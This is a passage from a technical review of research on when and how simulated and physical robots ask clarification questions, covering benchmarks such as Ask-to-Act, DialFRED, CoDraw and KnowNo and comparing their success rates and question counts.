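CoIN-Bench excludes directions, but its results don't show how much asking questions helps either. GG-Nav, which can ask, found 30.0%, 31.9% and 19.6% of the targets in the benchmark's three parts. MTU3D, which cannot, found 27.8%, 26.5% and 8.7%. In the first two parts, MTU3D did better than a random guess among six objects would, so it may have been given more than the kind of object to find, or the targets may have been easier to find than the distractors. The two systems also differ in much more than their ability to ask, so even the wide gap in the third part, on new kinds of object, doesn't measure what the questions added.

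## Simulated household, building and drawing tasks

The navigation agents only had to stop near the right object. A household robot must also do something with the object, such as carry it to a table, and its instructions may leave the action or the destination unclear. Researchers have tested agents on such tasks in simulated homes, in the block-building game Minecraft and in a drawing game.

### Ask-to-Act: fetching one of several cups

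Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, introduced Ask-to-Act, a task much like the example of the four cups. A simulated robot starts at a random place in a home and receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table." The action and the destination are clear, but the home contains several cups and the user wants a particular one. The robot has to find the candidates, ask about them and deliver the right one. The candidates can differ in five ways:

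- appearance, as with a blue, a white and an orange shoe
- location, as with similar red cups on different tables
- size, as with a large and a small red bowl
- appearance and location together
- size together with appearance or location

The robot can ask three kinds of yes-or-no question: "Is it the red cup?", "Is the object on the kitchen counter?" and "Is it the large cup?" A language model generates the answers in advance from a text description of the home and the target. Each task takes one to four questions.

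The researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM with only 0.5 billion parameters, to produce actions, which made it a VLA. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the camera images so far, its past actions and the user's answers. One image normally takes up 729 tokens, the units in which the model processes its input, so the researchers compressed each image to four tokens to make room for a long search. The model then outputs either a question or one of 116 ready-made skills, such as "pick red bowl", and a filter blocks anything else. The simulator carries out the skills, so the model doesn't have to learn how to move the robot's arm.

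Training used reinforcement learning with this reward at each step:

reward = 10 (task completed) + 2.5 (subgoal reached) + u (useful question) − 0.05 (question over the limit) − 0.01 (every step)

Llama 3, a language model, supplied the information for the subgoal and question terms of the reward. Given a description of the whole home, the instruction and the target's identity, it listed the subgoals, such as picking up the green cup, and the question sequences that would identify the target efficiently. If a task needs three questions, each useful one earns a reward u of 0.33, so a task's questions can earn at most 1 point. When four cups of different colours stand on one table, "Is it the red cup?" earns this reward and "Is it on the table?" does not. By default, the question limit is the smallest number of questions that can identify the target.

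The robot was trained in 63 homes and tested in 20 others. The "new tasks" in the table also had harder ambiguities than the training tasks, for example three or four candidates instead of two. The last column gives the number of questions the robot asked in new homes for each question it needed to ask.

| Method | Success, new homes | Success, new tasks | Questions asked per question needed |
|---|---|---|---|
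| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, subgoal rewards only | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no option to ask | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text description of the whole home, with examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 |
| Random candidate, perfect planner | 37.3% | 23.7% | 0 |

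Without the option to ask, the trained model did about as well as a program that chose at random among the candidates. That program knew where every candidate was and always completed the delivery, so better navigation alone could not have raised success in new homes much above 37%. The full model must therefore have used the answers to identify the object the user wanted. Few of the navigation studies can show this, because their answers also helped the agent find its way.

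The model needed the reward for useful questions. When it was rewarded only for completing the task, it never succeeded and never asked a question. When it was rewarded only for subgoals, it asked almost four times as many questions as it needed and still did no better than chance. As in the shopping game, the benefit of a question comes only later, and here the robot may have to cross a room before it picks up the right cup. The full reward gives the model credit as soon as it asks a useful question.

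The supervised model learned by imitating about 40,000 successful runs of a program that first explored the home and then asked questions written by a language model. On new tasks, the model asked only 0.8 questions for each one it needed. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest this may be why it did worse.

The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative because the version that used camera images had no worked examples in its prompt. When GPT-4o was given a text description of the whole home, adding examples raised its success in new homes from 56.1% to 96.2%. With examples and a description of only what the robot had seen so far, it reached 61.8%. GPT-4o could therefore choose questions well enough once it knew the format and the contents of the home, and much of its difficulty was in exploring and seeing.

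Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained models that could ask one, two or four questions more than necessary without a penalty. Models with a higher limit succeeded more often but also asked more questions. Each question beyond the limit deducts only 0.05 points, while completing the task earns 10, so an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. In the earlier example with the cups, it had to raise that chance by five percentage points. Users who dislike being questioned might prefer a much larger penalty.

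The model chose from a fixed menu of valid question templates, so these results don't show whether it can word its own questions or interpret a reply such as "No, the white one". Every task also needed at least one question, so the results don't show whether the model would ask unnecessary questions when an instruction was clear. Ramrakhya and colleagues restricted the questions to allow automatic checking, and they expect rewards written by a language model to be less accurate for open-ended questions.

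### DialFRED: where it is, what it looks like and which way to turn

In *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a robot in a simulated room receives a short instruction, such as "Open the microwave", and can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn. A program reads the answer from the simulator and fills in a template, for example "The knife is silver and made of metal."

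One network asks questions and another carries out the task. The questioning network first learned to imitate questions that people had chosen for similar instructions. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with 1 point for success and deductions of 0.05 for each question, 0.1 for a question the program could not answer and 0.01 for each step. The table gives results for 1,363 tasks in rooms that were not in either network's training data.

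| When the robot asks | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.3% | 0 |
| At the start, with a random type of question | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| When unsure of its next action, with a random question | 29.5% | 0.52 |
| Receives every answer at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| Trained questioner, at the start only | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Trained questioner, at any time | 33.6% | 0.71 |

The trained questioner did 15 points better than a robot that never asked and about 6 points better than one that asked at random. The 15-point difference is less certain because the robot that never asked used an acting network trained without answers. The trained questioner also did slightly better than the robot that received every answer, which could be due to chance, but it needed far fewer answers. Asking more often brought little benefit. A version that could ask at every step averaged 21 questions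 per task and succeeded 34.7% of the time.

Most of the trained questioner's questions were about location (65%) or direction (21%), and only 14% were about appearance. According to *HELPER-X* (2024), which tests a prompted language model on the same benchmark, a robot in DialFRED must find a particular instance of an object type, so an answer about location can identify the object as well as guide the search, as in the navigation studies. When Gao and colleagues withheld half the answers about location and retrained the questioner, the share of its questions about direction rose to 38% and its success fell only to 32.2%. Directions apparently made up for most of the missing location information, so much of the original benefit probably came from help with the search.

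### TEACh, and an agent that answers itself

DialFRED's household tasks are short. *TEACh* (2021) covers longer ones, such as making breakfast. It contains over 3,000 conversations between a person who knows the task (the Commander) and a person who controls the robot (the Follower). According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the Follower takes 131 actions on average. Pairs of hand-written programs completed about 24% of these tasks, while a learned Follower paired with a simple program as Commander completed almost none.

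Few of the utterances in TEACh are clarification questions. *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents* (2022) labels all 39,500 utterances, and *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) finds only 675 labelled passages that resemble requests to clarify an instruction. A program trained on these conversations would have many more examples of carrying out actions than of asking for clarification.

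Shen, Bis and colleagues (2023) built *ELBA*, an agent for TEACh that decides when to ask questions. It calculates the entropy of its probabilities for the next action and object. If the entropy is above a threshold, the agent generates several questions with answers and picks one of the most relevant pairs. It keeps the pair if the answer lowers the entropy.

In this procedure, the agent sees the answer before it decides whether to ask, which would be impossible with a person. Some answers come from the simulator and others from the agent's own predictions of the steps ahead. These predictions may help the agent organise its work, but they add no information about what the user meant.

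Asking questions raised the agent's success rate only slightly. In rooms it had not seen in training, the agent completed 5.7% of tasks, compared with 4.9% for the same model without questions. In familiar rooms, it completed 15.8%, compared with 15.1%. The share of individual goals it met in familiar rooms rose more, from 15.7% to 19.2%. In new rooms, answers from the templates alone left the success rate at 4.9%, so the evidence that outside information helped there is weak.

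The agent also asked far too many questions, averaging 44 per task. A version that asked every three steps did slightly better, but asked 102. In a small study of six examples, people judged 81% of the questions and answers relevant to the task but only 61% relevant to the current step. In one failure, the agent asked about the colour of a cabinet before it had picked up the salt shaker that was to go inside.

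The DialFRED and ELBA scores come from small networks, so they are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Shen and colleagues also added questions to HELPER, an agent built on a large language model, and its success rate rose from a previously reported 9.5% to 11.1%.

### When the action or the placement is unclear

Some requests specify neither the object nor what to do with it. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I'm thirsty", which a robot could satisfy with a bottle of water or a cup. The system uses GPT-5 to infer which objects would serve the purpose and looks around if it cannot see one. It planned more than 80% of its test tasks correctly. Inference suits requests that several objects would satisfy, but a robot cannot use it to determine which of two shelves a person has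 in mind for the cup.

The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains 509 conversations between pairs of people, an architect who sees a target structure and describes it, and a builder who places coloured blocks. Placement causes much of the difficulty. The builder may know that the architect wants a row of blocks but not its colour or exactly where it goes.

*Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (Shi, Feng and Lipani, 2022) sorts the builders' 4,904 utterances into eight types. About 19% were questions about an instruction, such as "What color?", and another 5% were about the whole task, such as "What are we building?" A further 21% checked work the builder had already done. Checking afterwards is practical in this game because the builder can easily remove a misplaced block, but a robot cannot undo some actions, such as slicing the wrong tomato.

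Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the builder would build, ask for clarification or say something else. It was right 80.1% of the time, but always predicting building would have scored 75.3%. The network predicted a question at 63.8% of the moments when people had asked one, but the published figures imply that only about a third of its predicted questions matched a real one.

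When the network also had to choose the blocks, its overall accuracy fell to 72.3%, below that of always predicting building. Its building score also fell, from 35.0 to 28.4, on a scale where 100 means the same actions as the human builder. The network never wrote a question or received an answer, so these results do not show whether asking would have improved the structures.

The 2022 IGLU competition also used block building, but its organisers collected the questions without a live conversation. One person built a structure and wrote instructions for it. Later, another person read the instructions and either followed them or wrote a question that nobody answered. Madureira and Schlangen (2024) report in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* that the best entry scored 0.75 out of 1 at predicting when people would ask. They doubt that such data can teach a program when to ask, because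 they think real questions arise from acting with a partner.

### Learning when to ask from a drawing game

*CoDraw* (2017) contains live conversations from a game in which one person, the Teller, describes a clip-art scene and another, the Drawer, tries to recreate it. The Drawer has to choose each picture and its size, direction and position, but the instructions often leave out some of these details. For example, "a tree to the left" could mean a small tree at the edge or a large one near the middle.

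Madureira and Schlangen (2023) found 8,807 clarification requests in 9,993 of these games, though nearly 60% of the games had none. *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (2023) adds labels for what each request was about. The most common subject was how objects should be placed relative to each other, followed by their position in the scene. Questions about which object the Teller meant were less common, except when the Drawer had to choose among versions of the boy or girl with different poses and expressions.

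Madureira and Schlangen trained a network to predict, from the conversation and the drawing, whether the Drawer would ask for clarification next. Its average precision was 0.347. Ranking turns at random would score about 0.11, and ranking every turn with a request above every turn without one would score 1. A similar network that only had to recognise requests already made scored 0.988, so the hard part was deciding when to ask.

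The network also relied on the wrong evidence. Removing the Teller's earlier instructions from its input made almost no difference, but removing the Drawer's earlier messages lowered its score from 0.399 to 0.312 on the development games. It had apparently learned that a Drawer who has already asked will probably ask again, which is little help in judging whether the latest instruction is clear.

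One possible explanation was that the network only observed the game, like the people who overheard the card-matching conversations. A program that never has to draw the tree does not need information about its size. In their 2024 study, Madureira and Schlangen therefore trained networks to predict the Drawer's actions as well as the questions, and showed them the pictures the Drawer could choose from. This helped much less than they had expected. The networks had more success learning which objects a question would concern once they were told that the Drawer had asked one.

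### Why people's questions are hard to imitate

Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, checked how consistently people asked for missing details in CoDraw. They found 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned a picture without giving its size. Drawers responded with a clarification question 23% of the time, and only 27% of those questions concerned size, so they asked for the missing size about 6% of the time. When the location was missing, they asked for it about 24% of the time.

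A Drawer who says nothing may be guessing, or may expect the size to come up later. CoDraw makes waiting easy, because the Drawer can move or resize pictures at any time and the Teller may look at the drawing once during the game. A network trained on the transcripts treats each silent turn as an example of when not to ask, even if a question would have helped. The data also lack player identities, so researchers cannot separate cautious players from bold ones.

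DialFRED's annotators disagreed too. When two people each chose a question for the same instruction, their agreement was only 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They knew they were supposed to find a useful question, so the low figure may mean several questions were equally good. Even then, a network trained to imitate one choice at a time learns to treat the others as mistakes.

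Imitation worked in the shopping game because every example followed the same rule. People don't follow a consistent rule in their conversations, so a model may not learn one from more examples.

Even if people were consistent about when they asked questions, they might be poor models for a program to imitate, because different instructions are difficult for people and programs. Testoni and Fernández used a drawing program's uncertainty to predict when human Drawers would ask a question at the same point in the game. The average precision was 0.188, compared with 0.142 for random predictions. An instruction that is obvious to a person may leave the program uncertain, and a program trained to imitate people would then not ask when it needs help.

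### Asking when the program itself is unsure

Testoni and Fernández therefore gave their drawing program a different rule. For each picture, the program assigns probabilities to the sizes small, medium and large. If their entropy exceeds a threshold, it generates a question such as "What size is the tree?", and another program gives the correct answer from the original scene. The researchers compared this rule with other ways of deciding when to ask about size.

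The program got 76.9% of the sizes right without asking questions. Its accuracy was 77.3% when it asked at the turns where people had asked about size, 80.1% when a network trained on people's questions determined when to ask, and 87.3% when its own uncertainty determined this.

The program asked about 3.5 questions per game to get 87.3% of sizes right, while the network trained on people's questions asked at most 1.5. With a higher uncertainty threshold, the program asked only about one question per game and still got 82.4% right. For the same number of questions, the imitation-trained network did hardly better than asking at random times. This is good evidence that the program's own uncertainty was a better signal for when to ask than the behaviour of human players.

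These questions may not all have resolved ambiguity. The drawing program was a small network that could misinterpret a clear instruction, and an answer such as "The tree is small" may have been easier for it to process than the Teller's own words. Some questions may have been about details the Teller had already given. The whole drawing also improved only modestly, with its similarity to the original rising from 3.31 to 3.40 out of 5.

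A rule that makes a model ask more questions may not help. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests this with GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks, which require actions but no robot. Without this rule, the model asked a question in roughly a quarter of the trials. When it had to ask at least one, its average completion score rose from 0.762 to 0.776 on one group of information tasks and fell from 0.582 to 0.549 on another, but both changes were small enough to be chance. On 36 trials of tasks that required an action, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, and the model took 26 steps on average instead of 17. The drop in score could also be chance, but the results don't suggest that the model had been asking too little.

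## Experiments with physical robots

A simulated robot can pick up a cup with a single command, but a physical robot has to find the cups in a camera image, work out which ones fit the request and grasp one. It can overlook a cup, mishear the user's answer or drop the cup. Most experiments with physical robots are small, with 36 to 220 trials per study or system, but several compare the same robot with and without clarification questions.

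### From a camera image to a question

Shridhar and Hsu (2018), in *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction*, presented INGRESS, a robot arm that picks up everyday objects a person describes aloud. It works through these steps:

1. A detector outlines the regions of the image that may contain objects.
2. A captioning network calculates how probable the user's words would be as a description of each region. It also writes its own caption, and a second measure compares this caption with the user's words.
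3. A clustering program uses both scores to separate the regions that fit from those that don't.
4. If several regions fit, another network scores them in pairs, which lets the robot use phrases such as "on the left".
5. If more than one candidate is still left, the robot points at one and asks about it, for example "Do you mean this blue plastic bottle?"

The robot uses two measures because each can correct the other's mistakes. The first can mistake a partly visible tube of crisps for a red cup. The second treats "glass" and "cup" as nearly the same in meaning, but it gives every word equal weight, so "a blue cup on the table" scores high against "a red cup on the table".

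The user can answer yes or no, or correct the robot with "no, the cup on the left". The robot then repeats the same steps on the remaining candidates with the new description.

In a test of the robot's questions, sixteen participants each worked through ten scenes, for a total of 160 trials. The robot received an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick up the cup" with four cups in view, and asked about one object. The participant then had to choose a different object as the target and correct the robot. Half the participants used INGRESS. The other half used a robot that pointed at objects, asked "Do you mean this object?" and accepted only yes or no. Both systems identified the right object in every trial, but INGRESS asked an average of 1.16 questions and the other robot asked 1.91.

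This comparison favours INGRESS because only its users could say which object they wanted. It also lacks a useful baseline without questions, because the experiment was designed so that the robot's first choice was always wrong.

In about 79% of their corrections, users copied the form of the robot's question. When the robot asked about "this apple on the bottom right", for example, a user would reply "no, the apple on the top left". Some participants said they would not have used such descriptions otherwise. A well-worded question can therefore show people what kind of answer the robot can use.

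### Weighing a question against a wrong object

INGRESS asks whenever more than one candidate object remains. *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) models the choice between asking and fetching as a POMDP, the planning model described earlier. The robot stood at a table with two bowls, two markers and two spoons, and the objects in each pair differed only in position. It combined the user's words with the direction of their pointing arm.

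The robot earned 10 points for choosing the right object and lost 12.5 for a wrong one. It lost 6 for pointing at an object and asking "This one?", and 1 for waiting for the user to say more. The researchers first set the penalties to the number of seconds each action took, then adjusted them in trials. When two markers are equally likely, guessing scores −1.25 points on average, while asking and then choosing scores 4 if the answer is reliable. Once the robot is more than about 73% sure of one marker, guessing scores higher on average, and a clear pointing gesture from the user can make it that sure.

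Sixteen users made 54 requests each. For a third of the requests, the robot never asked questions. For another third, it asked when unsure, as determined by its model. For the rest, it asked at least one question and continued until it was 95% sure. For half the users, the objects were close together and the user stood farther away, so pointing was less precise. In this layout, asking when unsure raised accuracy by 11.1% over never asking and took 0.59 seconds longer, a time difference that could be due to chance. In the easier layout, all three policies were more than 97% accurate, and always asking took 3.28 seconds longer than asking when unsure.

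Whitney and colleagues had expected the robot that always asked to be the most accurate in the harder layout. It was slightly less accurate than the one that asked when unsure, though the difference could be due to chance. The speech recogniser sometimes heard "yes" as "hand", so every extra question risked another error. The robot's model assumed that people answer truthfully 99% of the time, but even a truthful answer could be misheard.

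The robot that never asked questions could still wait for another word or gesture, so it could use more information than a single-pass system. Waiting sometimes failed because users did not realise the robot needed more information, and the interaction stalled.

### Objects that cover each other

In *INVIGORATE* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a robot retrieves objects from clutter, where it may be unclear which object the person wants or which objects lie on top of others. The robot keeps probabilities for both and updates them after every question or grasp. It can ask a question such as "Do you mean the cup on top?", or go for the most likely target, removing anything that blocks it. If none of the detected objects seems to be the target, it can clear them away and look underneath. Each question deducts 2 points from the robot's score, and retrieving the wrong object deducts 10.

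Zhang and colleagues had ten people each choose and describe a target in ten cluttered scenes, which gave 100 test cases. Their robot retrieved the right object in 83 of them. A system that always followed the best match, without tracking probabilities or asking questions, succeeded in 68. When they removed only the robot's ability to ask questions, its success rate was about 17% lower, mainly because it took the wrong object. The full system asked an average of 0.65 questions per case. An experimenter answered the questions and removed by hand any object the robot failed to grip, so these figures measure how well it chose objects, not how well it gripped them.

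The option to clear objects away also mattered. When the system that followed the best match could not detect the target at the start, it nearly always failed because it took the closest match in view.

In one of INVIGORATE's failures, a person asked for a "remote" when there were two, a white one in the open and a black one partly hidden at the back. The person wanted the black one, but the robot's vision system gave it a very low score, so the robot took the white one without asking. A robot that misses one of the possible objects may not ask which one the person means.

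### Asking about colour and position

Asking about one object at a time is slow when many objects fit the description. In *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation*, Yang, Lou and Choi (2022) let their robot ask about colour, as in "What is the color of the target, red or green?", or about position in a three-by-three grid. It can also point at an object and ask "Do you mean this one?" The rewards are the same as in the four-cup example, except that a pointing question deducts 0.3 because the arm has to move.

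After each answer, the robot updates each object's probability according to how well the answer fits it, as Answerer in Questioner's Mind does. Suppose two cups are equally likely to be the one the user means, and the colour network gives the first an 80% probability of being red and the second 10%. If the user says "red", the first cup's probability rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The second cup keeps the other 11%, since the network may be wrong about its colour.

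Yang and colleagues prepared 70 tests, each with an ambiguous request and 8 to 10 objects on a table, and ran six methods on them.

| Method | Right object, out of 70 | Questions per test |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, no questions | 32 | 0 |
| Describes the likeliest object and asks for confirmation | 52 | 3.84 |
| Random questions from the attribute planner's menu | 55 | 3.74 |
| Planner of Whitney and colleagues | 57 | 3.20 |
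| Planner from a later version of INGRESS | 60 | 2.69 |
| Attribute planner | 64 | 2.03 |

The random questions in the third row are a control that most comparisons of dialogue and single-pass prediction lack. They raised the number of correct objects from 32 to 55, so most of the improvement came from having any answers at all. Choosing the questions well added nine more correct objects and nearly halved the number of questions asked.

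Seventy tests are enough to establish that asking helped here. The gain from 32 to 64 objects is 46 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The attribute planner's lead of four objects over the INGRESS planner could easily be chance. However, the attribute planner also led on about 1,500 photographs, where it found 92.7% of the targets and the two earlier planners each found about 87%.

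With the photographs, the robot's program asked 1.42 questions on average even when the description was already clear, nearly as many as the 1.71 it asked about ambiguous descriptions. The questions about clear descriptions raised accuracy from 85.5% to 98.9%, so they made up for errors in matching words to objects. A better vision model would make many of them unnecessary.

SeeAsk, the system in *Towards Open-World Interactive Disambiguation for Robotic Grasping* (2023), uses large pre-trained vision-language models (VLMs) to handle unfamiliar objects and freely worded answers, and a conventional decision process to choose what to do. It succeeded more often than earlier systems and asked more informative questions. *CLUE* (2026) uses a VLM's attention, the internal weights that link words to parts of the image, to decide when to ask.

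### KnowNo: setting the threshold from past cases

In most of these systems, when the robot asks depends on rewards that researchers set by hand. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, let the user choose a success rate instead. Their method, KnowNo, works with a language model that plans a robot's actions:

1. The model reads the request and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. A program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
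2. The model picks one of the five. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose among those left.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction. The researchers collect N past requests for which they know the right option, and calculate 1 minus the score the model gave that option. They sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position

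k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the failure rate the user accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. If this value is q, the threshold is 1 − q.

Suppose that there are nine past requests and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. The model gave the right options scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, the eighth value is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the threshold is 0.30. Now someone says "bring me the cup", and the model produces these scores:

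| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Red cup on the counter | 0.48 | Yes |
| Red cup on the table | 0.34 | Yes |
| Green cup | 0.10 | No |
| White cup | 0.06 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options are left, so the robot asks which red cup the person wants. If the first cup had scored 0.90, the robot would have fetched it without asking.

The method works because the new request is drawn from the same source as the nine old ones. If the right options for all ten requests are ranked by score, the new request's option is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It falls below the threshold only in the last two, so KnowNo keeps the right option 80% of the time.

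This 80% is an average over many possible sets of past requests, but a robot in use has only one. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such sets. To guarantee 85% this way, the robot has to aim for about 89%. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

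KnowNo can meet its target success rate even when the language model's scores are inaccurate, but it then asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E regardless of their content, yet KnowNo with GPT-3.5 chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. It asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2-L.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on physical robots, including an arm and a mobile robot. The arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, but its planner had information about only some of them. The mobile robot worked in an office kitchen, where requests included "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one.

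| Robot | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Decisions with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting arm, no questions | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen robot, no questions | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The sorting arm using KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of its 50 trials. A simpler rule, which added options until their total score reached a set level, had to ask at 72% of the steps to plan as well as KnowNo. The person always chose from a list, so these results show the value of receiving the right answer but don't test whether wording a question well helps.

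### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if future requests resemble past ones, so a threshold from one kitchen may not suit another household. It also requires the person to answer correctly, the text description to include the relevant objects, and the robot to be able to carry out its plan. The kitchen robot planned correctly 87% of the time, but because it could not always carry out its plans, it completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target.

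Even when these conditions hold, the guaranteed success rate is an average over all requests. A robot could meet it by handling nearly every request for a cup while failing most requests for medicine, if requests for medicine were rare. The threshold gives both mistakes equal weight, unlike a planner that weighs each question against how harmful an error would be.

KnowNo also does not limit the number of questions. If the scores are true probabilities, it keeps the list of options as short as possible on average, but this does not necessarily minimize how often it asks. *LBAP* (2024) builds on KnowNo by combining the model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible.

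### Joining questions to an action model

KnowNo passes its chosen action to a separate controller, much as Ask-to-Act relied on ready-made skills. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, built a system that both asks questions and controls the arm's movements directly. It joins a small VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, to a model that produces movements, and they trained it in two stages:

- **Asking:** The VLM learned from 1,150 dialogues that a larger model had written about 410 images and people had checked. Each dialogue starts with an ambiguous instruction and ends with a clear one. The VLM also learned to signal whether it should ask, act or refuse because the object is missing.
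- **Acting:** The researchers froze the VLM and trained the movement model on 410 demonstrations by people who steered the arm. A small adapter between the two combines the clarified instruction with what the camera sees.

With the VLM frozen during the second stage of training, the system succeeded in 93% of pick-and-place tests. When the researchers let the VLM keep learning during that stage, it lost its ability to resolve ambiguity, and the system failed every test.

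The main test had 11 tasks, such as pouring water from one of three coloured cups, with 20 trials each. Ask-to-Clarify started with ambiguous instructions and completed 82.7% of the trials. The researchers also tested three action models that cannot ask questions, and gave them the clear instructions from the start. Of these, π0 completed 79.1% of the trials, π0-FAST 39.1% and OpenVLA-OFT 20.5%. Ask-to-Clarify could therefore obtain the missing detail and still perform about as well as the best model that already had it, but the comparison does not measure how much asking helps. Ask-to-Clarify's success rate was nearly the same when it was given the clear instructions.

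Nine of the tasks have three possible targets and two have two possible block orders. A robot that chose at random and never dropped anything would therefore succeed in about 36% of trials. Questions clearly helped Ask-to-Clarify, but it had an easier job than a household robot would have. Its training dialogues came from images of the same tasks, and all the instructions in the main test were ambiguous, so the robot could not lose points for unnecessary questions.

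A 72-billion-parameter VLM that asked the questions and passed a clear instruction to π0 completed 78.2% of the trials. The difference from the integrated model's 82.7% could be chance, so a separate questioner may work as well, although it needs far more computing power. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (2025) more directly estimates how much resolving ambiguity helps. Its system, AmbResVLM, raised the average success rate of the action models it was paired with from 69.6% to 97.1% on real robots.

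### When another look is better than a question

All these robots rely mainly on the user for missing information. In the nine tabletop scenes described at the start, Liu and Yang compared asking the user with moving the camera. They adapted their two fixed-camera systems from SeeAsk. One asks the user to confirm a single candidate at a time, and the other asks them to choose between visible attributes.

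| System | Detail hidden or unreadable | Preference not stated | Target out of view | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate selection | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Fixed camera, confirms one candidate | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 9 |
| Fixed camera, offers attributes | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 8 |
| Moving camera, may also ask | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 |

Asking always led to the right object when the target was in view, but the questions could mislead when it was out of view. In one of the two out-of-view scenes, the fixed-camera systems asked about the boxes they could see, and the user accepted one instead of saying that the requested medicine was missing. In the other, both systems took a visible box without asking.

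The robot with the moving camera needed to ask a question in the two scenes where the user had an unstated preference, and moving the camera also helped it ask a better one. After reading the labels, it could offer three medicines by name, and the user could reply that they wanted one for stomach problems. The fixed-camera systems could describe the boxes only by position and appearance. The robot with the moving camera also asked a third question, which it could have avoided. It said that the medicine was not in view and asked about two other boxes. The user repeated the name, and the robot then found the medicine by looking further.

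A robot should therefore look again before it asks about a label, a hidden surface or an object that may be just outside the image. It should ask when only the person knows the missing information. This rule has exceptions because looking also takes time. In the scene that took 16 new views, a user standing beside the robot might have preferred a single question. Planners like those of Whitney and Yang could treat another look as one more action and weigh the time it takes against its expected benefit.

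Questions can also help a robot find an object it cannot see by narrowing down where the object might be. For *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Dogan, Patel and colleagues (2024) showed ten people a video tour of a home and had each of them instruct a robot to fetch eight objects. Only 29 of the 80 instructions gave the correct room and place, and 16 gave a wrong place. Someone who has forgotten where a cup is may still know that it is full of coffee, which makes a cupboard unlikely. The researchers' method asks about the property with the highest expected information gain about the object's location. These questions improved its predictions of the room and place on descriptions collected from users.

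### What nine scenes can support

In Liu and Yang's experiment, the system with a moving camera succeeded in all nine trials, and each system that asked from a fixed view succeeded in seven of nine. Nine trials give only weak evidence about success rates, since a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would have about a 13% chance of succeeding in all nine. The totals also depend on the mix of scenes, which the researchers chose to represent different kinds of missing information. The fixed-camera systems would have scored much lower if more targets had been out of view.

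A system limited to one image will fail every time the object it needs is out of view, so researchers need fewer trials to show this limitation. They would need more trials to find out whether a VLM can reliably tell when to look and when to ask. Qwen3.7-Plus asked one avoidable question, which suggests that it cannot always tell.

Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 trials per robot. Whitney and colleagues ran that many per system, as did Lin and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues did so when comparing their planner with a simpler rule for when to ask. The smaller studies can detect large effects, such as the doubling from 32 to 64 objects in the attribute experiment, but they cannot rank methods that differ by a few successes.

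## Studies with live human partners

People answered the questions in several of the robot experiments, but programs answered them in most of the other studies. A program answers every question, no matter how many are asked, and usually has a full record of the target, so success with a program may not carry over to people.

### GuessWhich: a person in place of the questioner

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) used a game called GuessWhich, in which a person tries to find a secret picture in a set of similar ones by questioning a program that can see it. The person starts with a one-sentence caption, asks nine questions, and then clicks on pictures until they find the right one. The person asks and the program answers, which reverses the roles in a clarification dialogue.

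The researchers compared two versions of the answering program. One had learned to imitate human answers. The other had learned the same way and then practised with a questioning program through reinforcement learning. In an earlier test with programs in both roles, this practice had improved the secret picture's rank from about 1,000th to about 500th out of roughly 10,000.

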